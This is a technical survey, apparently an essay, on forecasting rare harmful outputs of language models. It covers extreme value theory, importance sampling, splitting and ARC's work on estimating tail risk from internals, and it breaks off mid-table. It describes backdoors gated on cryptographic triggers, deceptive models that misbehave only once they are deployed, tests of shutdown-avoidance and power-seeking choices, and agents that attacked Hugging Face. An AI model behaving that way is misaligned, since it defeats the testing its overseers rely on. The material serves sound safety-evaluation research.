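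Fitted limits are fragile because the shape is hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives a standard approximation for the standard error of the shape, (1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the shape and n is the number of values above a high threshold. Suppose a station has 70 readings above 35 °C, and the best fit has a scale of 2 degrees and a shape of −0.25. The upper limit is then 43 °C. The standard error of the shape is about 0.09, and if the true shape is one standard error higher, at −0.16, with the same scale, the limit is 47.5 °C. A reading of 46 °C, which the first estimate rules out, would then be possible but very rare.

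The two studies got different results when they added the 2021 temperatures to the fit. One concluded that the event would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change. The other found that the formula no longer fitted the data well at many stations, as if that year's maxima came from a different distribution. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes past heatwaves with similar ingredients and attributes the difference in 2021 to the exceptional strength of several of those ingredients. Zhang and colleagues point to a more unusual factor, a plume of moist air over the Pacific whose moisture had condensed and released heat a few days earlier.

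Weather forecasters did much better than these statistics. They predicted the unprecedented temperatures several days ahead, although model runs started ten days before the peak did not predict how hot it would get. This reverses the usual comparison between weather and climate, because a forecaster who can see the heat building doesn't need to know how rare it is. Someone watching an agent's run might likewise see an attack developing even if earlier statistics gave no reason to expect it.

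### Pooling stations and model runs

A single station's record contains few extremes, so Zhang and colleagues pooled data from 438 stations, covering 1950 to 2020. Their model accounts for one heatwave affecting many stations at once, and lets temperatures depend on greenhouse gases, El Niño and drought. More than 96% of the 2021 station temperatures were below the model's median estimates of the upper limit.

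The fit excluded 2021, but the researchers knew what had happened and were looking for a model that could explain it. Also, a limit above the observed temperature shows only that the event was possible, which is much weaker than a good estimate of its probability.

Researchers can get far more years of data from climate models than from any temperature record by pooling the simulated years from every run in an ensemble. A hundred runs of 70 years contain 7,000 years of simulated weather, in which an event with a return period of 1,000 years should occur about seven times. Researchers can then count events that nobody has observed and study how each one developed, instead of extrapolating a curve. *Extremes on Rewind* generates ensembles of 1,000 members for cases that include the 2021 heatwave.

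Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study by McKinnon and Simpson that searched a large ensemble of model runs for places where the distribution of temperature maxima had a similar shape to that in the Pacific Northwest. The model could produce heat more than 4.5 standard deviations above average, as in 2021, but only about once in 100,000 years. The 2021 heatwave may be less surprising than that rate suggests. If the world has 1,000 regions with roughly independent weather, one of them should have a 100,000-year heatwave about once a century, and researchers will study that one. The model may also underestimate how often such heat occurs, and more runs wouldn't reveal this because they would all share the same error.

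AI developers can pool runs of the real system, so they don't have this problem. But they can't run it enough times to count events that occur once in trillions of queries, so some form of extrapolation is hard to avoid.

### From temperatures to prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied extreme value theory to elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular prompts produce a harmful answer. A prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and the method uses such near misses in the same way as the river's yearly maxima. The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts from the highest ones among 1,000.

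A probability can't exceed 1, so the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score that has no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score is −2.22 for p = 0.0001, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail (ξ = 0), the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

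The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. To find the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds, we set S(Q) to 1/n, which gives −ln n = aQ + b, and therefore

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting back, the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). (The paper has ln n − b in this step, apparently a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line before.)

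On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001. The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is ¾. The logarithm is −2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about −1.69 for 100,000, which makes p about 0.02. So if testing covered 1,000 prompts and use covers 100,000, the chance of the behaviour on the worst prompt would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50.

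The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled. If p for the worst of the 1,000 prompts had been 0.0005, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 0.006. With p = 0.002, it would have been about 0.06.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the maximum elicitation probability, M, among n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. It differs from the behaviour rate, which also includes the contribution of prompts below the threshold.
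- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse experiments concerned dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets of these prompts and checked the forecasts against much larger subsets. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly without sampling thousands of answers.

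They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts. The table shows each method's average error as a factor, converted from a logarithmic scale. Its last row comes from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
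| Worst-query risk, misuse | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 19 | 330 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline used the same prompts but was far less accurate, which supports the view that typical cases are a poor guide to extreme ones.

In the headline test, which used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The broader worst-query test included evaluation sets of only 100 prompts, and 72% of its forecasts were that close. Straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues worry most about low forecasts because they give developers a false sense of security.

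The average error was a factor of 47, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. But many of the true probabilities were tiny, some below 10⁻²⁰, and for those even a thousandfold error makes no practical difference.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer needs, the researchers sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would remain the highest gave an error of a factor of about 3.

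To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The same model then followed these instructions while answering multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when nothing in the evaluation set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when forecasts matter most. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

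None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a day's traffic of a billion prompts would extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but checking that would require measuring the elicitation probabilities of a billion prompts.

### What ten points can show

The ten highest scores among 1,000 prompts run only from about the one-in-100 to the one-in-1,000 level. By the approximation Zhou gives, the standard error of the shape parameter ξ would be about 0.3 with ten points. In the worked example, a curve with ξ = −0.3 through the same two points gives 0.004 for the worst prompt in 100,000, and a curve with ξ = 0.3 gives 0.29. The straight line gives 0.02 because it assumes ξ is zero, and ten points are too few to test that assumption.

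Jones and colleagues justify assuming a shape of zero by analogy with the way a model's errors decline during training, which they present as intuition. Zhou's measurements provide some indirect support. He scored the toxicity of four models' answers to 30,000 prompts each. At first the tails looked very heavy, with shapes of 0.9 to 1.2, but this was an artefact of a toxicity score that can't go above 1. After he converted the scores to an unbounded scale and looked further into the tail, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. But these scores are for single answers, and elicitation probabilities could have a different tail.

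Zhou also found that a small sample can easily mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the shape by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. He calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold from each.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method on real prompts. They took messages to ChatGPT that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, where they fitted the method to 250 prompts and made a forecast for 2,050, the forecast was too low by a factor of about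 60.

They divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise. The highest score in a sample is on average rarer than its rank suggests, so forecasts from ten points tend to be too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the evaluation set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use, and it always makes the forecast too low.

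*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate predictions of worst-case risk on unseen prompts. But the researchers predicted only from 30% of a dataset to the other 70%, and both parts could contain rewordings of the same question.

### Prompts and behaviours out of reach

The method needs evaluation prompts from the same distribution as the prompts the model gets in use. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in that distribution, and their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts as real ones can. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest kind of attempt to get the password and used it to forecast the other kinds. The squared error was about 4.5 times as large as when the fitting and forecast sets had the same mix of attempts.

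Predictions of the worst case can fail even when the two populations closely resemble each other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have a relative entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A developer could therefore show that this month's prompts are statistically almost the same as last month's and still be badly wrong about this month's worst case.

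The method also requires some prompts to come closer to failure than others. The patchy model described earlier had an elicitation probability of 0.5 on one prompt in 50,000 and zero on the rest. A sample of 1,000 prompts would probably contain only zeros, so there would be no line to fit. A backdoor that opens only for an exact string causes the same problem. More realistically, ordinary prompts might have small positive probabilities because the model sometimes says something rude, while the dangerous prompts work through a different mechanism. The probabilities for ordinary prompts could then form a perfectly straight line that gives no information about the dangerous ones.

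A sample can miss a dangerous kind of prompt even when that kind is fairly common. In the password experiment, 0.32% of prompts were attacks that a search algorithm had optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a better curve to the 44 scores wouldn't help if those scores carry no information about the optimised attacks.

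Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large part, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. Training could reduce this error by raising the risk to match the forecast, so their main method blocks changes that would raise a prompt's score. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about sixty on new passwords and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

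The training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so someone must already have found that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new sets of the kinds they had trained on. They also warn that a model trained this way may score lower without becoming safer, for example if it leaks the password after the part of the reply that the score covers. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their models with 4 billion weights. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none.

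## Sampling rare behaviour on purpose and correcting for it

Forecasting from near misses requires knowing how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, and plain sampling is a slow way to estimate that. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 rollouts, a tester needs about a million rollouts to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. For a thousand such prompts, the tester needs about a billion rollouts.

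Engineers and physicists have faster methods for rare events. They sample in a way that makes the event common, then correct for how much more common they made it.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a tester has a variant of a model that gives harmful answers far more often than the original does. Let P(a) be the probability that the original gives the answer a to some prompt, and Q(a) the probability that the variant does. Let h(a) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original's elicitation probability is then

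Σ P(a) h(a) = Σ Q(a) × [P(a)/Q(a)] × h(a)

The two sides are equal because Q(a) cancels, but the right-hand side is an average over the variant's answers. The tester can therefore draw k answers from the variant and compute

(1/k) Σ w(aᵢ) h(aᵢ), where w(a) = P(a)/Q(a)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. To calculate an answer's weight, w(a), the tester runs the finished answer through both models, multiplies each model's token probabilities together, and divides one product by the other.

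For example, suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the variant half the time, and the variant is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 50 of 100 answers from the variant will be harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the original's true rate. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and getting the same precision by sampling the original would take about a million answers.

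Real weights are uneven, and a few huge ones can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the original also fails in a second way, by starting to refuse and then giving the harmful information anyway. It does this in 1 of every 1,000 answers. The variant rarely starts to refuse, so it does this in only 1 of every 100,000 answers, and each such answer has a weight of 100. This second kind of failure raises the true elicitation probability to 0.0011.

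If the tester draws 1,000 answers from the variant, there is a 99% chance that none of them fails in the second way. The estimate is then about 0.0001, which is 11 times too low, and its apparent standard error is only 3%. In most of the remaining cases, one answer fails in the second way and adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. Nearly every estimate would therefore be badly wrong, even though the average over many repetitions would be right.

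Drawing half of the answers from the original prevents the absurdly high estimates, because no weight can then exceed 2. But it does little to help find the second kind of failure, since a mixed sample of 1,000 answers still has a 60% chance of containing none.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on five openly available chat models, using 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. They first used plain sampling to find out how much harmful behaviour is missed by taking only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The two figures were 0.3% and 17.9% for the best model, Olmo-3-7B, and 16.6% and 99.5% for the worst, Llama-3.2-1B.

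Even the ranking of two models can depend on how many answers the tester samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when the tester sampled few answers per request, but more of them beyond about 1,000 answers per request.

(Another language model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed, so some of the increase could be the judge's errors.)

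For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues made less safe variants of each model. More harmful variants also tend to differ more from the original, which makes the weights more uneven, so a more harmful variant isn't always better. The ideal variant would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so a single draw would be enough to estimate it, but building that variant would require already knowing the probability. The researchers instead used a tenth of the requests to search for the closest approximation among their variants. For all the models they compared, the chosen variant gave the smallest errors.

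The resulting estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent but leading questions. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The plain samples used as a check give imprecise estimates when harmful answers are this rare. If a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also excluded from the comparison requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. The check therefore provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000, yet some of the published estimates are far lower. Apart from one estimate of zero, the lowest example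 they list is five in a trillion.

### Rewording the request

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling would have taken far more. They had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around refusals. The probability often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording.

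Choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. But plain sampling confirmed much of the effect. When sampled 100 times per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the 100 requests in the original wording and to 61% in the worst rewording.

A precise elicitation probability for one wording may therefore be almost useless for estimating the behaviour rate. Suppose people use 26 wordings of a request equally often. If one has a 28% chance of a harmful answer and the others each have a one in eight million chance, the rate is about 1.1%, nearly all of it from that one wording. A tester with a fixed budget would probably estimate the rate better by measuring many wordings roughly than a few precisely.

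### Splitting

Splitting makes a rare event common without using a second model. It passes through a series of increasingly severe stages L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ on the way to the event E, and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

P(E) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(E | Lₘ)

If each of four factors is 0.1, their product is 0.0001. Each factor is easy to measure, so nobody has to wait for a one-in-10,000 event.

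*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester draws samples, scores their severity, and sets the first threshold so that some fraction pass. The tester discards the rest, copies those that pass, and makes random changes to the copies, keeping only changes that leave them above the threshold. A rule for accepting changes keeps the samples in the proportions in which they would naturally occur above that threshold. The tester then raises the threshold and repeats the process.

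With 1,000 samples at each of four stages, the estimate of 0.0001 would ideally have a standard error of about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 samples to reach the same standard error. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

Climate scientists have used a closely related method to study heatwaves. In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models using a large deviation algorithm*, Francesco Ragone, Jeroen Wouters and Freddy Bouchet (2018) ran a climate model many times in parallel. At regular intervals they dropped runs in which Europe was staying cool and copied runs in which it was getting hot, changing each copy slightly so that chaos would lead to different weather. After correcting for the copying, they could estimate the probability of heatwaves too rare to appear in ordinary runs, more than a hundred times as efficiently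 as with plain sampling.

### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that can be observed only from outside. Splitting requires small changes to samples, which are awkward to make with text. The paper's method, RareTrap, therefore starts from 200 random numbers and uses a small public model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Slightly changing the numbers produces a similar prompt.

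The events were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. Both waste computing power but aren't dangerous in themselves. One test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the stages work:

| Stage | Threshold, in tokens | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

The product is 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. The test used 3,700 answers, and plain sampling with that many would have found about one that long.

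The estimates depended heavily on the surrogate, because each surrogate produces a different reference distribution of prompts. The estimated rate of overlong answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate, but 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. Eshra and colleagues report changes of up to two orders of magnitude. Both figures can be right because they apply to different distributions. Neither distribution consists of real requests, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate how often the behaviour happens in use.

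They compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four set-ups, running RareTrap five times in each. In every set-up, the average of the five runs fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

The method also needs a severity score that starts rising before the event happens. Length is ideal, because an answer must pass 8,118 tokens to reach 20,000. Progress towards deleting a backup is harder to score. A backdoor that opens only for one exact string has no intermediate stages, since a string with 19 correct letters has the same effect as one with none. *SCARCE* (2026) identifies the need for experts to design the stages as the bottleneck in splitting, and instead learns from data how close each case is to the region where the system fails. That may help when the data include failures or near-failures.

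### Favouring unusual answers

Testers can also make an event common by favouring answers with an unusual score, a technique called tilting. If φ(a) is the score of an answer, the tilted probabilities are proportional to

e^(−λφ(a)) P(a)

With λ = −1, if one answer scores three points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases about 20-fold. P(a) appears in both the original and the tilted probabilities, so it cancels, and the tester can calculate the weights from only the model's answers and their scores.

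Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 8 million weights trained on simple children's stories. For their main results, they estimated how often the model would continue a single opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, with text that is very hard to read. To sample from the tilted distribution, they repeatedly cut the story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new ending using a rule based on the score. They repeated this with several values of λ and combined the results.

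Dorman and colleagues used about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples would, and measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Doubling the number of steps changed some of these estimates by nearly their own size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude.

Many of the rare stories were also odd rather than difficult to read, which a reader might not guess from the score. One featured a friend called "Trurururu" and soon broke down into the syllable "ru", repeated more than 50 times. The model gave some of these texts a high probability even though its training data contained nothing like them.

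Dorman and colleagues point out that each score took only about as many tokens as Google's Gemini models process worldwide in a second. Each score covers a single prompt, so scoring a million prompts would take about 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly what they say Gemini processes in a month.

### Copying promising beginnings

Dropping some runs and copying others also works on half-written answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) has the original model write many answers at once and groups them at checkpoints. Suppose there are 100 beginnings, each with weight 1/100, and ten look likely to turn harmful. The tester could make ten copies of each of those ten, each with weight 1/1,000, and keep one of the other 90 at random, with weight 90/100. The expected total weight of harmful answers stays the same, so the final estimate is unbiased.

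But if the one remaining ordinary-looking answer turns harmful, it counts 900 times as much as one of the copies. A tester would normally keep more than one such answer, but copying can still bring back the problem of huge weights if the beginning of an answer gives little idea of how it will end.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses that problem by judging the beginning of each answer on the complete answers it could lead to, rather than on how it looks so far. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with splitting in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Their method, like those of Angell and Dorman, deals with the randomness in how a model writes its answer.

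### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a less safe variant of the model without calculating any weights. They blend the scores that the variant and the original model give each possible next token, using a number α that runs from 0 (only the variant) to 1 (only the original). They measure how often blends comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate wherever it is below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

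For example, if the blend complies 20% of the time at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.6, the rate falls by a factor of five with each step of 0.1. Four more steps give an estimate of about 6 in 100,000 for the original. But a tester who measures the second rate with 100 rollouts could easily see two or six compliant answers instead of four. With two, the estimate would be 2 in a million, and with six it would be about 5 in 10,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this sensitivity by using steps of 0.05 and fitting the line to all the usable points.

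They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They had sampled 100,000 answers to each request to find out which ones the model ever complied with. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

That is a test of ranking. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a request that sometimes worked than to one that never did. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave this score unchanged, so a good score doesn't show that the probabilities are right. They also plot some estimates next to the true rates, but the 30-fold saving is for ranking.

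The method also ranked requests better than importance sampling did. But importance sampling might have done better if Pernice and Aranguri had searched for a variant closer to the original, as Angell and colleagues did, instead of sampling directly from the less safe variant.

### The methods compared

| Method | Event | What varies at random | Access needed | Lowest probability that plain samples could check |
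|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | The answer to a fixed prompt | The model's weights | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Extrapolation from a variant | Complying with a harmful request | The answer to a fixed prompt | Token scores from both models | About 1 in 100,000, for ranking only |
| Tilting | Text that is very hard to read, or very probable or improbable | The answer to a fixed prompt | Answers only | About 1 in a million, in a tiny model |
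| RareTrap | Overlong or repetitive answers | Mainly the prompt | Answers only | Not stated (four set-ups checked) |

A developer needs two different probabilities, one over the model's answers to a given prompt and one over prompts. Extreme value theory can connect them by extending accurate estimates for a few prompts to many more. Importance sampling can also be applied directly to prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* does this by searching for inputs that lead to the rare output.

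All of these checks were limited to probabilities high enough for plain sampling to be practical, but the methods would be most useful for lower ones. In the earlier example, a model with 36,500 dangerous opportunities a year needed a probability of misbehaving below about one in 3.6 million for each. None of the experiments on safety-related behaviour checked a probability that low.

### Whether the variant fails in the same way

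Importance sampling and extrapolation are both ways to learn about a model by studying a variant that misbehaves often. This works only if the variant's failures include the original's.

When the original model complies with a harmful request, it has usually failed to refuse, and a variant that seldom refuses will probably write much the same text. The agreement between importance sampling and 10,000 plain samples supports this for fairly common failures, but it is weaker evidence about the rarest ones, which may come about differently.

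It seems less likely to hold for agents. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they wrongly believed that a grader would check their transcripts. A variant that was less inclined to follow rules might attack earlier and for other reasons. The sample would then contain many attacks with tiny weights, and might never include the kind of attack that the original makes.

Extrapolation can also miss a second kind of failure. Suppose that as the blend approaches the original, open compliance falls steadily to one in a million, while answers that start with a refusal and then comply rise from almost nothing to one in 10,000. Open compliance would account for nearly all the failures in every blend where failures are common enough to measure, so the measured points could lie on a perfect line and still give an estimate 100 times too low.

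On long tasks, the weights can vary too much to give a reliable estimate, even when the two models' failures match. Suppose the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by 5%, in random directions. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the weights then typically vary by a factor of about two. Over an agent's run of 100,000 tokens, they vary by a factor of about seven million, so a handful of runs would determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, but they tested it only on single answers.

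A tester can partly check a variant by taking failures that the original has produced, in tests or in use, and calculating how likely the variant is to produce each one. In the earlier example, an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies would have a weight of 100, compared with 0.0002 for the others, which would show that the variant was missing a kind of failure. This check requires no new sampling, but it works only for failures that someone has already seen.

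## Estimating a probability from the network's internals

Importance sampling and splitting both need failures, or cases that come close to failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use the network's weights to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, so that the estimate doesn't depend on anyone having seen a failure.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the problem. Let M be a model, D a reference distribution of inputs, and C a detector that outputs 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

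P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

even if nobody can find an x that makes C output 1.

### Triggers that are easy to check and infeasible to make

ARC particularly wants to detect models that behave well in training and testing but would cause harm later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can fake the date in a prompt, so a sophisticated model might misbehave only after seeing evidence that they can't fake. ARC's example of such evidence is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will eventually solve.

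For example, the puzzle could be to find the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Anyone can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number that long in a reasonable time. If the model misbehaves only when the factors appear in its input, testers can't trigger the misbehavior, but anyone can once the factors are published.

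But the network still has to check the answer, so its weights must contain the check. Someone who understood the weights well enough might see that the network multiplies two numbers, compares the product with a stored number, and acts differently if they match. That person could estimate how often a match occurs without knowing the stored number's factors.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* makes a similar point with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 scrambled bits. Finding a text that gives a chosen output is infeasible. But the bits behave like 256 fair coin flips, so the probability that a random text gives that output is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

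ARC argues that even estimates this small can be useful, because they only have to distinguish deceptive models from harmless ones. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, which should make its probability of catastrophic action much higher, even if still tiny.

### A toy network

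A simple version of the proposal describes the activations in each layer with a normal distribution and calculates how the next layer changes that distribution, without running the network on any particular input.

Consider a toy network with 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first layer replaces negative inputs with zero. The second layer adds up the results, and a total above 70 counts as a catastrophe. The calculation has three steps:

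1. After the first layer, each activation has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341.
2. The activations are independent, so their means and variances add. The total has a mean of 39.9 and a variance of 34.1, which gives a standard deviation of 5.84.
3. If the total is normally distributed, the threshold is 5.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of passing it is about 0.13 in a million.

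The true probability is about 1.8 in a million, so this estimate is 14 times too low. The activations can be large but never negative, which makes the total slightly lopsided. A standard correction for lopsidedness raises the estimate to 0.6 in a million, and the next correction in the series raises it to 1.3. These corrections use cumulants, a sequence of numbers that starts with the mean and variance, followed by measures of how a distribution differs from a normal distribution.

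The second step assumes that the activations are independent. If every pair instead had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because all the activations responded to the same feature of a prompt, the variance of the total would be 10.9 times as large. The same calculation would then give a probability of about 6%.

ARC's version tracks correlations between pairs of activations, so it could allow for this. But other kinds of dependence can still make its estimate wrong. ARC gives the example of a complicated function h that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But a simple distribution can't express how h(x) depends on x, so the calculation treats the two results as independent and puts the probability of outputting 1 at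 0.5 instead of 1.

The same mistake can be far larger for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. If the conditions instead always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

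ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain. Modelling all the layers together could fix the example with h but raises another problem. If the model of the activations includes only combinations that real inputs can produce, it can assign a catastrophe a positive probability only if it includes a real trigger, which may be infeasible to find. If it includes impossible combinations, it may predict that a network will fail internal consistency checks that it always passes. ARC suggests tracking summary numbers, such as averages and correlations, without requiring them to come from any actual distribution.

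### The first test on language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton reported ARC's first experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with one, two and four layers that always output the most probable next token. The rare event was a model outputting one particular token. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Apart from any fixed opening, each token in a prompt was independent of the others.

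To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A token at the lower end would turn up only about four times, so its measured probability is rough. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

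Two of the methods used importance sampling on prompts. One raised the probability of input tokens that favoured the target, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that mattered in combination.

The other two methods extrapolated from the network's activations or output scores. The simpler one assumed that the gap between the target's score and the highest score was normally distributed. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded each sample's activations just before the output and split them into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It assumed that the two parts were independent and paired every part along that direction with every remainder, which turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial samples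 that would produce the target.

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, converted from squared errors on a logarithmic scale:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution for the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
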